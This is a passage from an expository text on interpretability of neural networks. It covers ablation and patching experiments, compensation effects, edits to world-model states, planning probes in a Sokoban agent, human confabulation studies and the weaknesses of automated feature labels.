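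Testing on new kinds of input helps with both problems. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible translation that worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on unfamiliar names. For the cart, the researcher could fit an alignment on short poles and test it on long ones, then repeat the search on untrained networks. If the alignments work equally well on the untrained networks, their success reflects the search more than the training.

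### Compensation after an ablation

An edit can also have too small an effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed facts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is the change in the output when everything after that layer stays as it was, with its total effect, which also includes the response of the later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although we might expect it to be larger because removing a layer could disrupt whatever depends on it.

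When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the same answer. Other late layers, which normally lowered the model's confidence in its leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 units of support would have reduced the total by only about 3. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

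The word "repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds. Ahmad and colleagues found a simpler explanation for much of the compensation they studied. They gave four language models true and false statements, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for over half of its verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of doses and measured the contribution of other parts further on. If a part switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat until the dose falls past some threshold. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

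$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and $\gamma$ is the slope. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 were counterweights: the stronger the main signal, the more they opposed it. Ablating the main neurons took away the signal they were opposing, so their opposition shrank, and at low enough doses some of them supported the verdict instead.

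The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. This is good evidence against a damage switch in those parts. But Ahmad and colleagues used a single kind of task and chose directions connected with words for truth and falsity, so the results don't show that every backup in every network is a counterweight.

Both studies make it harder to interpret an ablation that has little effect. If removing the cart's four directions barely changes the predictions, the network may not use them, or other directions may compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the suspected backups at the same time can distinguish these cases, and a range of doses gives more information than a single deletion. New images can also help a world model recover from an edit. If the researcher edits the state at step 41, the image at step 42 shows where the cart and pole really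 are, and the encoder can correct much of the error. Repeating the edit at every step, or running a rollout without new images, removes that source of correction.

### States the network never visits

No input to the toy network could produce the patched state (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero unless it is patched. Larger networks have many such states. Training never tested the network's behaviour in them, so a bad prediction after an edit may show only that the edit produced a meaningless state. In the cart example, zero ablation set the activity to 0, when its usual values were 1 and 3. A fall in the return might have come from that unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of information about the push.

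Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear for doses between −1 and +1 but levelled off beyond a full reversal, where the activity left its normal range. A line fitted only to extreme doses would have given the wrong slope. Keeping the activity along one direction within its usual range is not always enough, because its combination with the rest of the state may still be new. To address this, Aadithiyan chose for each edited state a real donor that resembled it in every other direction (the average cosine similarity was 0.86).

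A fair control direction has about as much natural variation as the direction under test, and removing it moves the state about as far. If most of the state's activity lies in ten dimensions, a typical random direction mixes those ten with many that hardly vary. Removing it may therefore do less damage than removing a direction that varies a lot but has nothing to do with actions. It also helps to check how close each edited state is to the nearest state in a normal recording.

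### A transistor for Donkey Kong

An edit can have a large, selective effect and still lead to the wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a chip that ran old video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. But some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that a transistor's function was specific to Donkey Kong.

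Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple general-purpose circuits, such as those that add binary digits, and none is specific to any one game. One game happened to depend on a circuit in a way the others didn't. The transistor's effect was selective only among the games the researchers tried, and another program that needed the same circuit would presumably have failed too.

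A researcher could make the same mistake with the cart. Suppose that ablating the four directions stops the agent from balancing the pole but not from swinging it up, while ablating comparable directions has no such effect. The researcher might conclude that the four directions hold the small corrective pushes used in balancing. But they might hold the cart's speed, which both tasks use but only balancing needs precisely. Testing the model on recordings in which the cart coasts without any pushes would help to separate these explanations. If the directions hold recent pushes, ablating them should do little harm to the model's predictions on these recordings, but if they hold the speed, the predictions should become much worse.

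## Interventions tested on rollouts and task performance

To show that the four directions help the agent, the researcher has to ablate them while the agent balances the pole and measure the return. Removing almost anything of that size could lower the return somewhat, so most of the work is in comparing the result with those of other ablations of the same size.

### An ablation experiment for the cart

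The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose the four directions using 50 recorded episodes, and use only new episodes after that.
2. Run the agent from 100 new starting tilts, once intact and once with the directions ablated at every step. Use the same tilts and the same random draws both times, so that each pair of episodes differs only in the ablation.
3. Repeat the ablation with 99 random subspaces that have the same number of directions and about the same variance.
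4. Measure the return, the accuracy of rollouts, and an ability that shouldn't depend on pushes, such as predicting a lamp that flashes on a timer.
5. In some episodes, stop the ablation partway through and check whether the agent's balancing recovers.
6. Repeat with only a quarter, a half and three quarters of the activity replaced.
7. Repeat everything, including the choice of directions, in networks trained from other seeds.

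Suppose the intact agent averages 480 points. Ablating the chosen directions lowers this to 310, while the 99 random ablations give averages between 420 and 475. Ablating the chosen directions therefore lowers the score more than any of the controls, which gives a p-value of 1/100. Of the 170 points lost, perhaps 30 are due only to disturbing that much activity.

Matching the variance is hard. If nearly all the activity lies in ten dimensions, as in the earlier example, a control with enough variance will have an overlap of about 0.4 with the chosen subspace. Ablating the control then removes part of the structure under test, which makes the control look too harmful. To avoid this overlap, the researcher can draw the controls at right angles to the chosen directions, but this leaves only six active dimensions. The 99 controls will all be mixtures of the same six directions, so they will count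 for much less than 99 independent comparisons.

The return is also a coarse measure of damage. It can't exceed 500, so an agent that balances easily could make worse pushes at every step and still score 500. Larger starting tilts would make the task hard enough for the damage to lower the return. Because the pole either falls or stays up, a gradual loss of information can also cause a sudden drop in return at some dose. The pole's average tilt will often show the damage at a lower dose.

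The recovery test helps distinguish a specific loss from general disruption. If the directions store the agent's last few pushes, the agent should balance normally again within a few steps, because each new push enters the state as the agent makes it. If it still balances badly a hundred steps later, the ablation has probably disrupted something broader.

### One edit, then twelve unaided steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, applied much of this design to rollouts. Their recurrent model had a 192-unit state and predicted the motion of two discs that collided with each other and with the walls of a square arena. It received noisy positions and velocities as numbers instead of images. Liu and Chen asked whether a single edit to the state could make the model continue as if one disc had been moving at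 a different velocity.

They first gave the model an observation that contained the changed velocity and checked that it predicted the right future. In the three networks they later used for the final test, at least 92% of cases passed in every group, above the required 80%. Without this check, a failed edit might mean only that the model couldn't predict such futures at all.

They then built the edit:

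1. In 1,024 cases, compute the difference between the state after the changed observation and the state after the original one.
2. Find the $r$ directions that account for most of these differences, and put them in a matrix $U_r$.
3. Fit a linear rule that takes the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change, and gives an amount $c$ for each direction.
4. In a new case, add the result to the state once, $z^* = z + U_r\,c$, and let the model run for 12 steps without observations.

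In the new cases, the rule had no access to the state that the changed observation would have produced. To pass, a rollout had to follow the simulator's changed future, leave unaffected quantities alone and stay physically valid. Liu and Chen scored cases with and without collisions separately, and fixed the list of values for $r$ in advance. One and two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed on both kinds of case in at least two of three networks.

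They then froze the procedure and trained three more networks from new seeds:

| New network | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, with collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | fail |

The correct edit passed in two of the three networks. This met the criterion set beforehand, but by the earlier calculation it only rules out success rates below about 14%. Random edits of the same length passed in none of the three networks. That control is fairly weak alone, since a random direction in 192 dimensions mostly misses the directions that matter. Edits meant for the other disc or for another moment are a better comparison because they differ from the correct edit only in their target, and they did not reproduce the intended future either.

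The four directions also worked in situations that were not used to choose them. Liu and Chen fitted the directions and the rule at step 7, then used them unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two of the three networks passed each time. A rule fitted only to changes in one component of velocity could also change both components at once. In the median network, 90% of these double edits passed, compared with 97% when the model received the changed observation.

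An edit to position failed. The researchers moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, in an arena where a disc's centre can range over 9.5 units. The edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test in all three development networks, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit. No network passed the check that required an edit aimed at the wrong disc to do worse.

The small size of the shift probably explains this. A disc that starts 0.2 units out of place stays about 0.2 units out of place until it hits something, so the unedited future was close enough to the target to pass. A velocity error of 0.2 grows into a position error of 0.6 over the 12 steps, each a quarter of a time unit long. Without the unedited runs as a control, the position edit would have looked like a success.

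The velocity result is good evidence that later predictions depend on the four directions, and that edits to them change what the researchers intended to change. However, these networks were trained on trajectories with sudden velocity changes, and Liu and Chen did not test this kind of edit in the networks they trained only on ordinary trajectories, so other world models may have no such compact subspace. The experiment also had no task. Every action was zero and there were no rewards, so it doesn't show whether the directions would help an agent.

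### A function without a fixed location

In a later paper, Chen and Liu tracked the edit after it entered the state. They found that within one step, most of the change had left the original four directions and lay in what they call the transported image, the directions to which the network's own dynamics had carried the original four. After 12 steps, 1.4% to 10.6% of the change was in the original directions and 87.8% to 98.3% was in the transported image.

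To find the transported image, they used the matrix $J_k$ that describes how a small change in the state at step $k$ alters the state at the next step. A small edit $\delta_0$ becomes, after $k$ steps,

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

and multiplying the four original directions by the same matrices gives the transported ones. The matrices depend on the current state, so the same edit takes a different path in each situation.

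A function can move from unit to unit, as in a simple memory made of five units in a row. At every step, unit 1 receives the latest push and each of the others copies the unit before it. The push from step 41 is in unit 1 at step 42, in unit 2 at step 43 and in unit 5 at step 46. The network always holds its last five pushes, but each push stays in a unit for only one step. Someone who looked only at unit 1 would wrongly conclude that the network loses each push after one step.

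Liu and Chen's subspace seems to resemble unit 1. Edits to it worked at five steps, so it was a reliable place to insert new information, even though the information left the subspace almost immediately.

For a tiny edit, the share in the transported image would be close to 100% by calculus, whichever four directions the researchers had started from. The high figures therefore show that edits of realistic size still move roughly as the linear approximation predicts, but they don't show that the network has a special moving structure for velocity.

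A second test gives better evidence of function. Chen and Liu took an unedited run, calculated the change the original edit should have produced by a later step, added it to the state at that step and let the model continue. They scored the result so that 0 meant no better than the unedited run and 1 meant as good as the original edit. Across nine networks, each scored with and without collisions, the 18 median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 were above 0.85. Seven of the ten networks they trained met all the criteria, which also included controls.

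The result also held in three LSTMs, a different recurrent design whose state had 384 numbers. Recovery was between 0.89 and 0.99, but this test was easier because the researchers took the initial edit from the state the network reached after the changed observation, instead of predicting it with a rule.

The linear approximation was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. When Chen and Liu used it to predict how the full edit would change the next eight steps, the median error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual change. Predicting no change would have given an error of 100%. Testing a small version of the edit on the cart and scaling up the result would therefore be unsafe.

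The effect of an ablation also depends on where it is applied and for how long. In the row of five units, ablating unit 1 at every step empties the whole memory within five steps. Ablating unit 5 at every step removes only the oldest push, and ablating any unit once removes a single push. A researcher who ablated the cart's four directions once and saw no change in the return might have missed a function that a longer ablation would reveal. Ablating the transported directions too would help, with random subspaces carried forward through the same matrices as controls.

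### Loops in recurrent policies

Some structures exist only in how a network's state changes over time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents whose policy was a recurrent network, with no separate world model. The agents solved mazes, seeing only the squares next to them, and played simple video games. Each agent attempted the same maze repeatedly, going back to the start after every attempt but keeping its recurrent state. Once it had settled on a route, its state traced a closed loop, returning to nearly the same values once per attempt. The researchers saw such loops with three recurrent designs and two training methods.

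The resets could cause this even without learning. An agent that keeps taking the same route from the same start receives the same sequence of observations each time. Suppose that each step of the network shrinks the distance between any two states to 95% of its previous value when both receive the same observation. The distance falls to 36% of its starting value over a 20-step route, and to 0.6% over five attempts. The network's state therefore ends up on the same loop wherever it began. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this and offer it as a potential explanation of their finding.

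One control compared how trained and random networks responded to a small change in their state. The gap between the original and changed states shrank over time in trained networks and grew in random ones. But as with the echoes in untrained networks, the result depends on the scale of the random weights. A random network with small enough weights would also shrink the gap, and would then loop whenever its observations repeated.

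Their other control was more informative about resets. They replayed one recorded cycle of observations to a trained network from 100,000 random starting states. Most of the loops that formed were what the researchers call "ghost orbits", which were stable as long as the recording kept repeating, but whose actions would not have produced those observations in the real maze. Only some clusters of loops had the right actions. Repeated observations can therefore produce a loop, but they aren't enough to make it self-sustaining. The researchers found no self-sustaining loops in random networks, but this is weaker evidence because a random network would hardly ever choose the right actions anyway.

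Li and colleagues then tested performance in one of their maze settings. They identified the dimensions of the state that correlated best with the shape of the agent's route. They took a state from a settled loop, scrambled parts of it, and gave it to the agent at the start of an episode:

| State at the start | Typical number of steps before the agent settled on its best route |
|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 |
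| Copied from a settled loop | about 50 |
| Copied, with everything except the behaviour-correlated dimensions scrambled | about 50 |
| Copied, with only the behaviour-correlated dimensions scrambled | about 250 |

The copied state saved the agent about 200 steps of exploration. The behaviour-correlated dimensions were enough to produce this saving, and scrambling them removed it. Scrambling all the other dimensions is a demanding comparison because it disturbs more of the state than scrambling an equal number of them would. This is some of the clearest evidence that a correlated subspace matters to an agent's success, though it comes from a single setting.

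The researchers inserted a single state, which is one point on a loop, so their four results are not evidence that the loop has a function. A network that stored its route as a constant pattern, without looping, could have given the same results. A test of the loop itself would move the state halfway round and check whether the agent then acts as if it were halfway along the route. Copying in a state from a different maze would test whether the state encodes the route. If it does, the agent should set off along the other maze's route.

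### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without a separate world model. The agent's recurrent state is laid out like the eight-by-eight board, with 32 units per square in each of three layers. The agent updates this state three times before every move.

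The researchers thought the agent might store a plan as two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". They trained linear probes to read these labels from the 32 units at each square. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so most of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves had happened inside the agent, not in the probes.

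If the labels form a plan, giving the agent more time should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the decoded labels became steadily more accurate. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three idle steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. An agent that searches back from the far end of the corridor should show this pattern.

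For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a longer one. The intact agent takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route. As a control, they used randomly initialised probes and scaled their directions to a similar length. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. Each figure covers 200 levels and is an average over five probes:

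| Layer | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box's path: trained probes | Box's path: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one probe to another. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own. In the third layer, the contrast with random directions is clear for both kinds of level.

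This outcome is unlikely to be an accident, because an edit that merely damaged the network would leave many levels unsolved, whereas here the agent competently carried out a worse plan. The researchers used the probes' directions to make the edits but scored the agent's moves, which avoids the circularity of scoring an edit with the probe that defined it. The edits specified only the start of the long route, but in the published examples the decoded labels changed to form a complete path along it, so the network seems to have computed the rest.

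The agent's development during training fits this account. Bush and colleagues examined versions of the network saved every million training steps, up to 50 million. The agent solved more extra levels when given time to think in versions where the probes decoded the labels better. This correlation is suggestive at best, because many abilities improve together during training. The five repetitions in the table are five probes applied to one trained agent, so they don't show how often training produces such plans. The researchers do report similar evidence from agents with other architectures.

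### Good returns with poor predictions, and the reverse

The evidence from probes, interventions and behaviour in Sokoban agrees, but accurate predictions and good performance often don't go together in world models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that earned high rewards with inaccurate rollouts. They also studied a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks and found no clear relationship between the accuracy of its rollouts at 30 steps (measured as an $R^2$) and its reward on each task (a rank correlation of −0.11). Tasks differ in difficulty, so better predictions could still help within a given task.

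In the cart experiments, models trained on images had trouble estimating speeds, so the researchers supplied the true speeds as an extra input. TD-MPC2's accuracy at ten steps rose from 30% to 81%, but its reward hardly changed. A third model, LeWM, learns only to predict its own latent states and relies on a separate planner. Adding the speeds raised its accuracy from 97% to 99.6% and its reward from 151 to only 178, while a version that received the full physical state earned 757. The researchers attribute the small changes in reward to the time needed to swing the pole up, which is longer than the 30 steps over which they had measured the improvement.

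You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain more generally why average prediction error can be a poor guide to success. A planner considers many sequences of actions, predicts the cost of each (how far it would end from the goal), and carries out the cheapest. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$ and $\hat{D}(u)$ its predicted cost, and let $g$ be the largest gap between them among the plans considered. If $\hat{u}$ is the plan that looks best and $u^*$ the one that really is best, then

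$$D(\hat{u}) \le \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \le \hat{D}(u^*) + g \le D(u^*) + 2g$$

The outer steps follow from the definition of $g$, and the middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat{u}$. If no prediction is wrong by more than 3 units, the chosen plan's cost is at most 6 units higher than the best plan's.

The usual measure of error, an average over recorded data, puts no limit on $g$, because some plans lead to states that the recordings don't contain. One badly underestimated cost can make the planner choose a bad plan. The search makes such mistakes more likely to affect the choice. As *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out, a planner that keeps the plans with the lowest predicted costs will tend to favour those whose costs the model underestimates.

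You et al. trained 12 networks, three seeds for each combination of two tasks and two training objectives. Prediction error on held-out data had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, compared with 0.62 for accuracy on the states the planner reached. On an object-pushing task, three networks trained to predict one step ahead had errors of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, while their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Within a single training run, the version with the lowest error succeeded 90% of the time, and the version from one epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

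These samples are small. With only a dozen networks, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction even if the measured one is near zero. Even with 100 test episodes per network, a success rate of 85% would have a standard error of nearly four points, so chance could account for part of the 14-point range. The researchers ask for a replication with five seeds. The argument about plans outside the data doesn't depend on these figures, but the experiments are consistent with it.

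The choice of planner affects success too. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) classes a failure as a search error if a different planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost measure and computing budget. It classes all other failures as model errors. When the researchers changed only how the planner made its decisions, success improved in ten of thirteen settings and fell significantly in none. A low return may therefore result from poor search even when the model's predictions are good.

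Dreamer's policy learns from rollouts during training but doesn't use them to choose a push afterwards. A direction that made those rollouts accurate could therefore have been essential for learning to balance, even if ablating it in the finished agent doesn't lower the return. To test this, the researcher would have to train a new policy on rollouts from the ablated model and compare its return with that of a policy trained on rollouts from the intact model.

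Each combination of results on the cart therefore has more than one possible explanation:

| Rollouts after ablation | Return after ablation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| worse | unchanged | The task doesn't need those predictions; new images correct the errors; or the directions mattered only while the policy was learning |
| unchanged | lower | The policy uses the directions to choose pushes, or the rollout test left out what matters |
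| worse | lower | The policy suffers because the state has become less accurate, or it uses the same directions for a separate purpose |
| unchanged | unchanged | The directions have no role in these conditions; other directions compensate; or the measurements are too blunt |

If ablating directions in the recurrent state worsens both the rollouts and task performance, the researcher can find out why performance fell by editing one use of the state at a time. In Dreamer, the researcher can give the policy an ablated copy of the state while the recurrence continues from the original, then do the reverse. If the return falls only when the policy receives the ablated copy, the policy is using those directions to choose its actions, and the damage to the rollouts is a separate effect. If the return falls only when the recurrence receives the ablated copy, the directions help the agent by keeping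 later states accurate.

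## How researchers and language models make up explanations

Even after a careful ablation, someone has to put the result into words. The researcher with the notebook wrote "action subspace" after seeing one correlation. Psychologists have studied how people come up with such explanations, often by asking them to explain an action or choice whose real cause the experimenter already knows.

### Explaining without access to the cause

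The best-known cases of made-up explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. An experimenter can show a picture to only one half, and usually only the left half can speak. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment from Michael Gazzaniga's research in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then chose matching cards. His right hand picked a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow scene. When the experimenter asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

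In a similar test, researchers showed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere, and he stood. When asked why, he said "Oh, I needed to stretch", according to *A little history goes a long way*. The two hemispheres may be less isolated than these stories suggest, since *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can report and locate objects anywhere in view. But neither patient's explanation mentioned the snow or the command.

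People with intact brains also give reasons for their choices that aren't the real causes. In the 1977 article "Telling more than we can know", Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces this research to that article. For example, employers often prefer the more attractive of two equally qualified candidates but say they chose on qualifications (*Reason and less*).

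In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues designed an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave would be clearly wrong. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the explanations for real and swapped choices on features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. A reader could not easily have picked out the false explanations.

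Some researchers doubt that the participants were unaware of the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported them, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed something and kept quiet. Some of the groups analysed were small, and a wider pupil doesn't prove conscious awareness. Still, the 87% probably includes many people who were being polite or didn't care enough to object.

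### How far the comparison holds

A researcher explaining a network is in a much better position than the split-brain patient, because the researcher can run experiments on the network for months, while the patient had no way to find out what his right hemisphere had seen. The researcher is also explaining something other than their own behaviour. *Reason and less* warns that even ordinary people's ignorance of their biases may differ from split-brain confabulation more than it resembles it, and the comparison with research is even weaker.

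The choice-blindness experiment is the most useful comparison because it suggests a test. A colleague could secretly swap the researcher's direction for one that tracks the pole's angle and see whether the researcher's explanation changes. Asking how sure the researcher feels would not help much, because *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions made on only weak internal evidence.

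The result from Grassi and colleagues has a counterpart in research. A researcher may notice that one network out of five doesn't fit the explanation and leave it out because nobody asked. This isn't confabulation, because people who confabulate believe what they say. Blind tests won't prevent such omissions, but reporting every run might.

### Names, examples and unreported choices

If the notebook had said "direction 3", a colleague would have asked what direction 3 does. "Action subspace" sounds like an answer to that question, so the colleague may never ask it. Published names can have the same effect. Calling the units that changed least in a robot's controller the "self" suggests that the robot represents itself, and calling a direction that tracks recent surprise "confusion" suggests that surprise affects what the network does next. No test had supported either suggestion. The name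 "plan" is better supported in the Sokoban agent, because the agent usually took the new route when researchers edited the supposed plan.

*Case Study*, an assessment of the Othello-GPT research, calls this problem "interpretive inflation". It accepts the results from probes and edits but objects to the term "world model", which suggests that the network can also reason about hypothetical positions. It prefers "linear board-state representation". The objection is weaker when researchers define "world model" first, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg did, because readers can then check the intended meaning, although the term still keeps its ordinary associations.

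Well-chosen examples can make a weak pattern look strong. If activity and push both follow bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.25 means that they fall on the same side of their averages 58% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.25)}{\pi}\approx 0.58$$

Suppose the researcher cuts the recordings into 200 clips and checks five well-separated moments in each. Activity and push will agree at all five moments in about 13 clips. If they were unrelated, they would still agree at all five in about six clips, so the researcher has enough perfect examples to fill a figure either way.

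A researcher can also change a hypothesis to fit each result. If activity along a direction correlates best with the last push, the researcher can say that the direction "records" actions. If it correlates best with the next push, the direction "prepares" them, and if it correlates best with a push five steps ago, the direction "remembers" them. Each reading is reasonable, but the researcher would have kept the name "action subspace" whatever the result, so none is good evidence that the name is right.

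Unreported choices have a similar effect on the statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. In the cart example, the researcher might try three time lags, four numbers of directions, two kinds of probe and three rules for dropping the opening steps, which makes 72 analyses. Many will overlap, but even if they amount to only 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 51%. Readers who see only the best analysis can't correct for the other 71.

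### Automatic labels for random networks

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers often use language models to label them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good labels show that a network has learned anything. Their method had three steps:

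1. Collect passages in which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the model the description and more passages with some words marked, and ask it whether the marks show where the feature is active.

The resulting score is 1 for perfect judgement and 0.5 for guessing. This version of the test is called fuzzing.

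The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions in which they had randomised either all the weights or all except the input and output embeddings. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced every input word's embedding with fresh noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

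For the largest model they published 16 randomly sampled features per version. The average scores are 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for both randomised versions and 0.49 for the noise control. The features from the later half of the network, eight per version, show what these averages hide:

| Version | Average score | Average spread over different words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 | 0.52 |
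| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The last column measures entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to only one word or word fragment. The random networks' features were almost that narrow. One responded to "vegetables" and another to the ampersand, both easy patterns to describe and recognise. The trained network's later features responded to a wider range of words, so they were harder to label and scored lower, even though they were probably more interesting.

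Some labels scored well without seeming to fit. One feature in a fully random network was active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The language model labelled it "Polite expressions of gratitude", and the label scored 0.946. Another feature was active on part of the name Ethel, but its label, which scored 0.937, described a place where people gather, sometimes specifically for children. In the trained network, by contrast, one feature was active on the company name Procter & Gamble in all five published examples, but its label mentioned only short fragments of words.

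The labels from the noise control look the most like confabulation. Those features had no consistent input to respond to, but the language model still described all 16 of them, usually with a list of parts of speech. Only one description was explicit that no pattern stood out. Scoring the labels revealed the problem, since they did no better than guessing. Scoring didn't reveal a problem with the labels from random networks, whose features do respond consistently to certain words. The method can therefore detect a made-up explanation of noise, but not the mistake of treating a by-product of the input and architecture as something the network learned.

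### Responses to the random-network result

Some interpretability researchers replied that none of this was surprising. Anthropic had tried a similar control in 2023 on a small model with random weights and found many features for single words, but few others that made sense. These researchers thought Heap and colleagues had found a weakness in the average score, not in autoencoders. Heap and colleagues now largely agree. They changed their paper's title from "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers" to one that mentions only the metrics, and they say autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models.

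In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Training could still change up to 36% of a direction's squared length, so the similar scores are less damaging to autoencoders than they seem. In a stricter version, they froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of autoencoders.

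The scores also depend on details that have nothing to do with the network. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the source of the text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. When a label was rephrased, the reliability of its fuzzing score was only 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in another, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. On three of the four measures, the top ten features in one random sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

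Average scores were much steadier than individual ones, so the comparison between trained and random networks is probably still valid, especially as Heap and colleagues found a similar result with a second, more reliable kind of score. But the score of 0.946 for "Polite expressions of gratitude" is almost no evidence for that label, and a researcher who publishes the ten best-scoring features may be publishing features that scored well by chance on one sample.

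Researchers who use a language model as an assistant should expect similar problems. If a researcher pastes in the correlation and asks what the "action subspace" is doing, the request already contains the interpretation, so a fluent reply adds no evidence. A more informative test would be to give the assistant the real data and a scrambled version in separate conversations, leaving the name out of both, and compare the replies.

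### Predictions published before training

In June 2026, a researcher described testing a favourite hypothesis against predictions written down in advance. The hypothesis was that a transformer's internal state contains a piece of information if, and only if, the network needs it to predict the next item in a sequence. The researcher trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of sequence: Othello games, Bach's music, routes through cities, aircraft flights, an abstract puzzle about rearranging eight objects, paths through mazes, and requests to a web server.

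For each domain, the researcher trained one network on real sequences, one on sequences with their items shuffled, and one on items shuffled across the whole collection. The researcher then tested the networks with probes, patching and ablation. The main measure was the gap between a probe's accuracy on the trained network and on an untrained one, averaged over five seeds.

The first five domains mostly seemed to fit. The gap was 0.344 for the Othello board and only 0.006 for the position of the beat within a bar of Bach, which the researcher thought irrelevant to the next note. In the city domain, a probe could recover the location with a gap of over 0.5, but this was less convincing than it looked because most of the effect of patching was already present in the embeddings, before the transformer had done any computation. The researcher had not published predictions for any of these domains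 beforehand.

For the other two domains, the researcher put dated predictions in a public repository before training the networks:

| Information | Prediction | Measured gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of a maze, late in the path | absent (at most 0.10) | 0.152 | failed |
| Size of the first response in a web session | present (at least 0.10) | 0.168 | succeeded |
| Number of large responses so far | absent (at most 0.10) | 0.291, or 0.220 after a control for position | failed |

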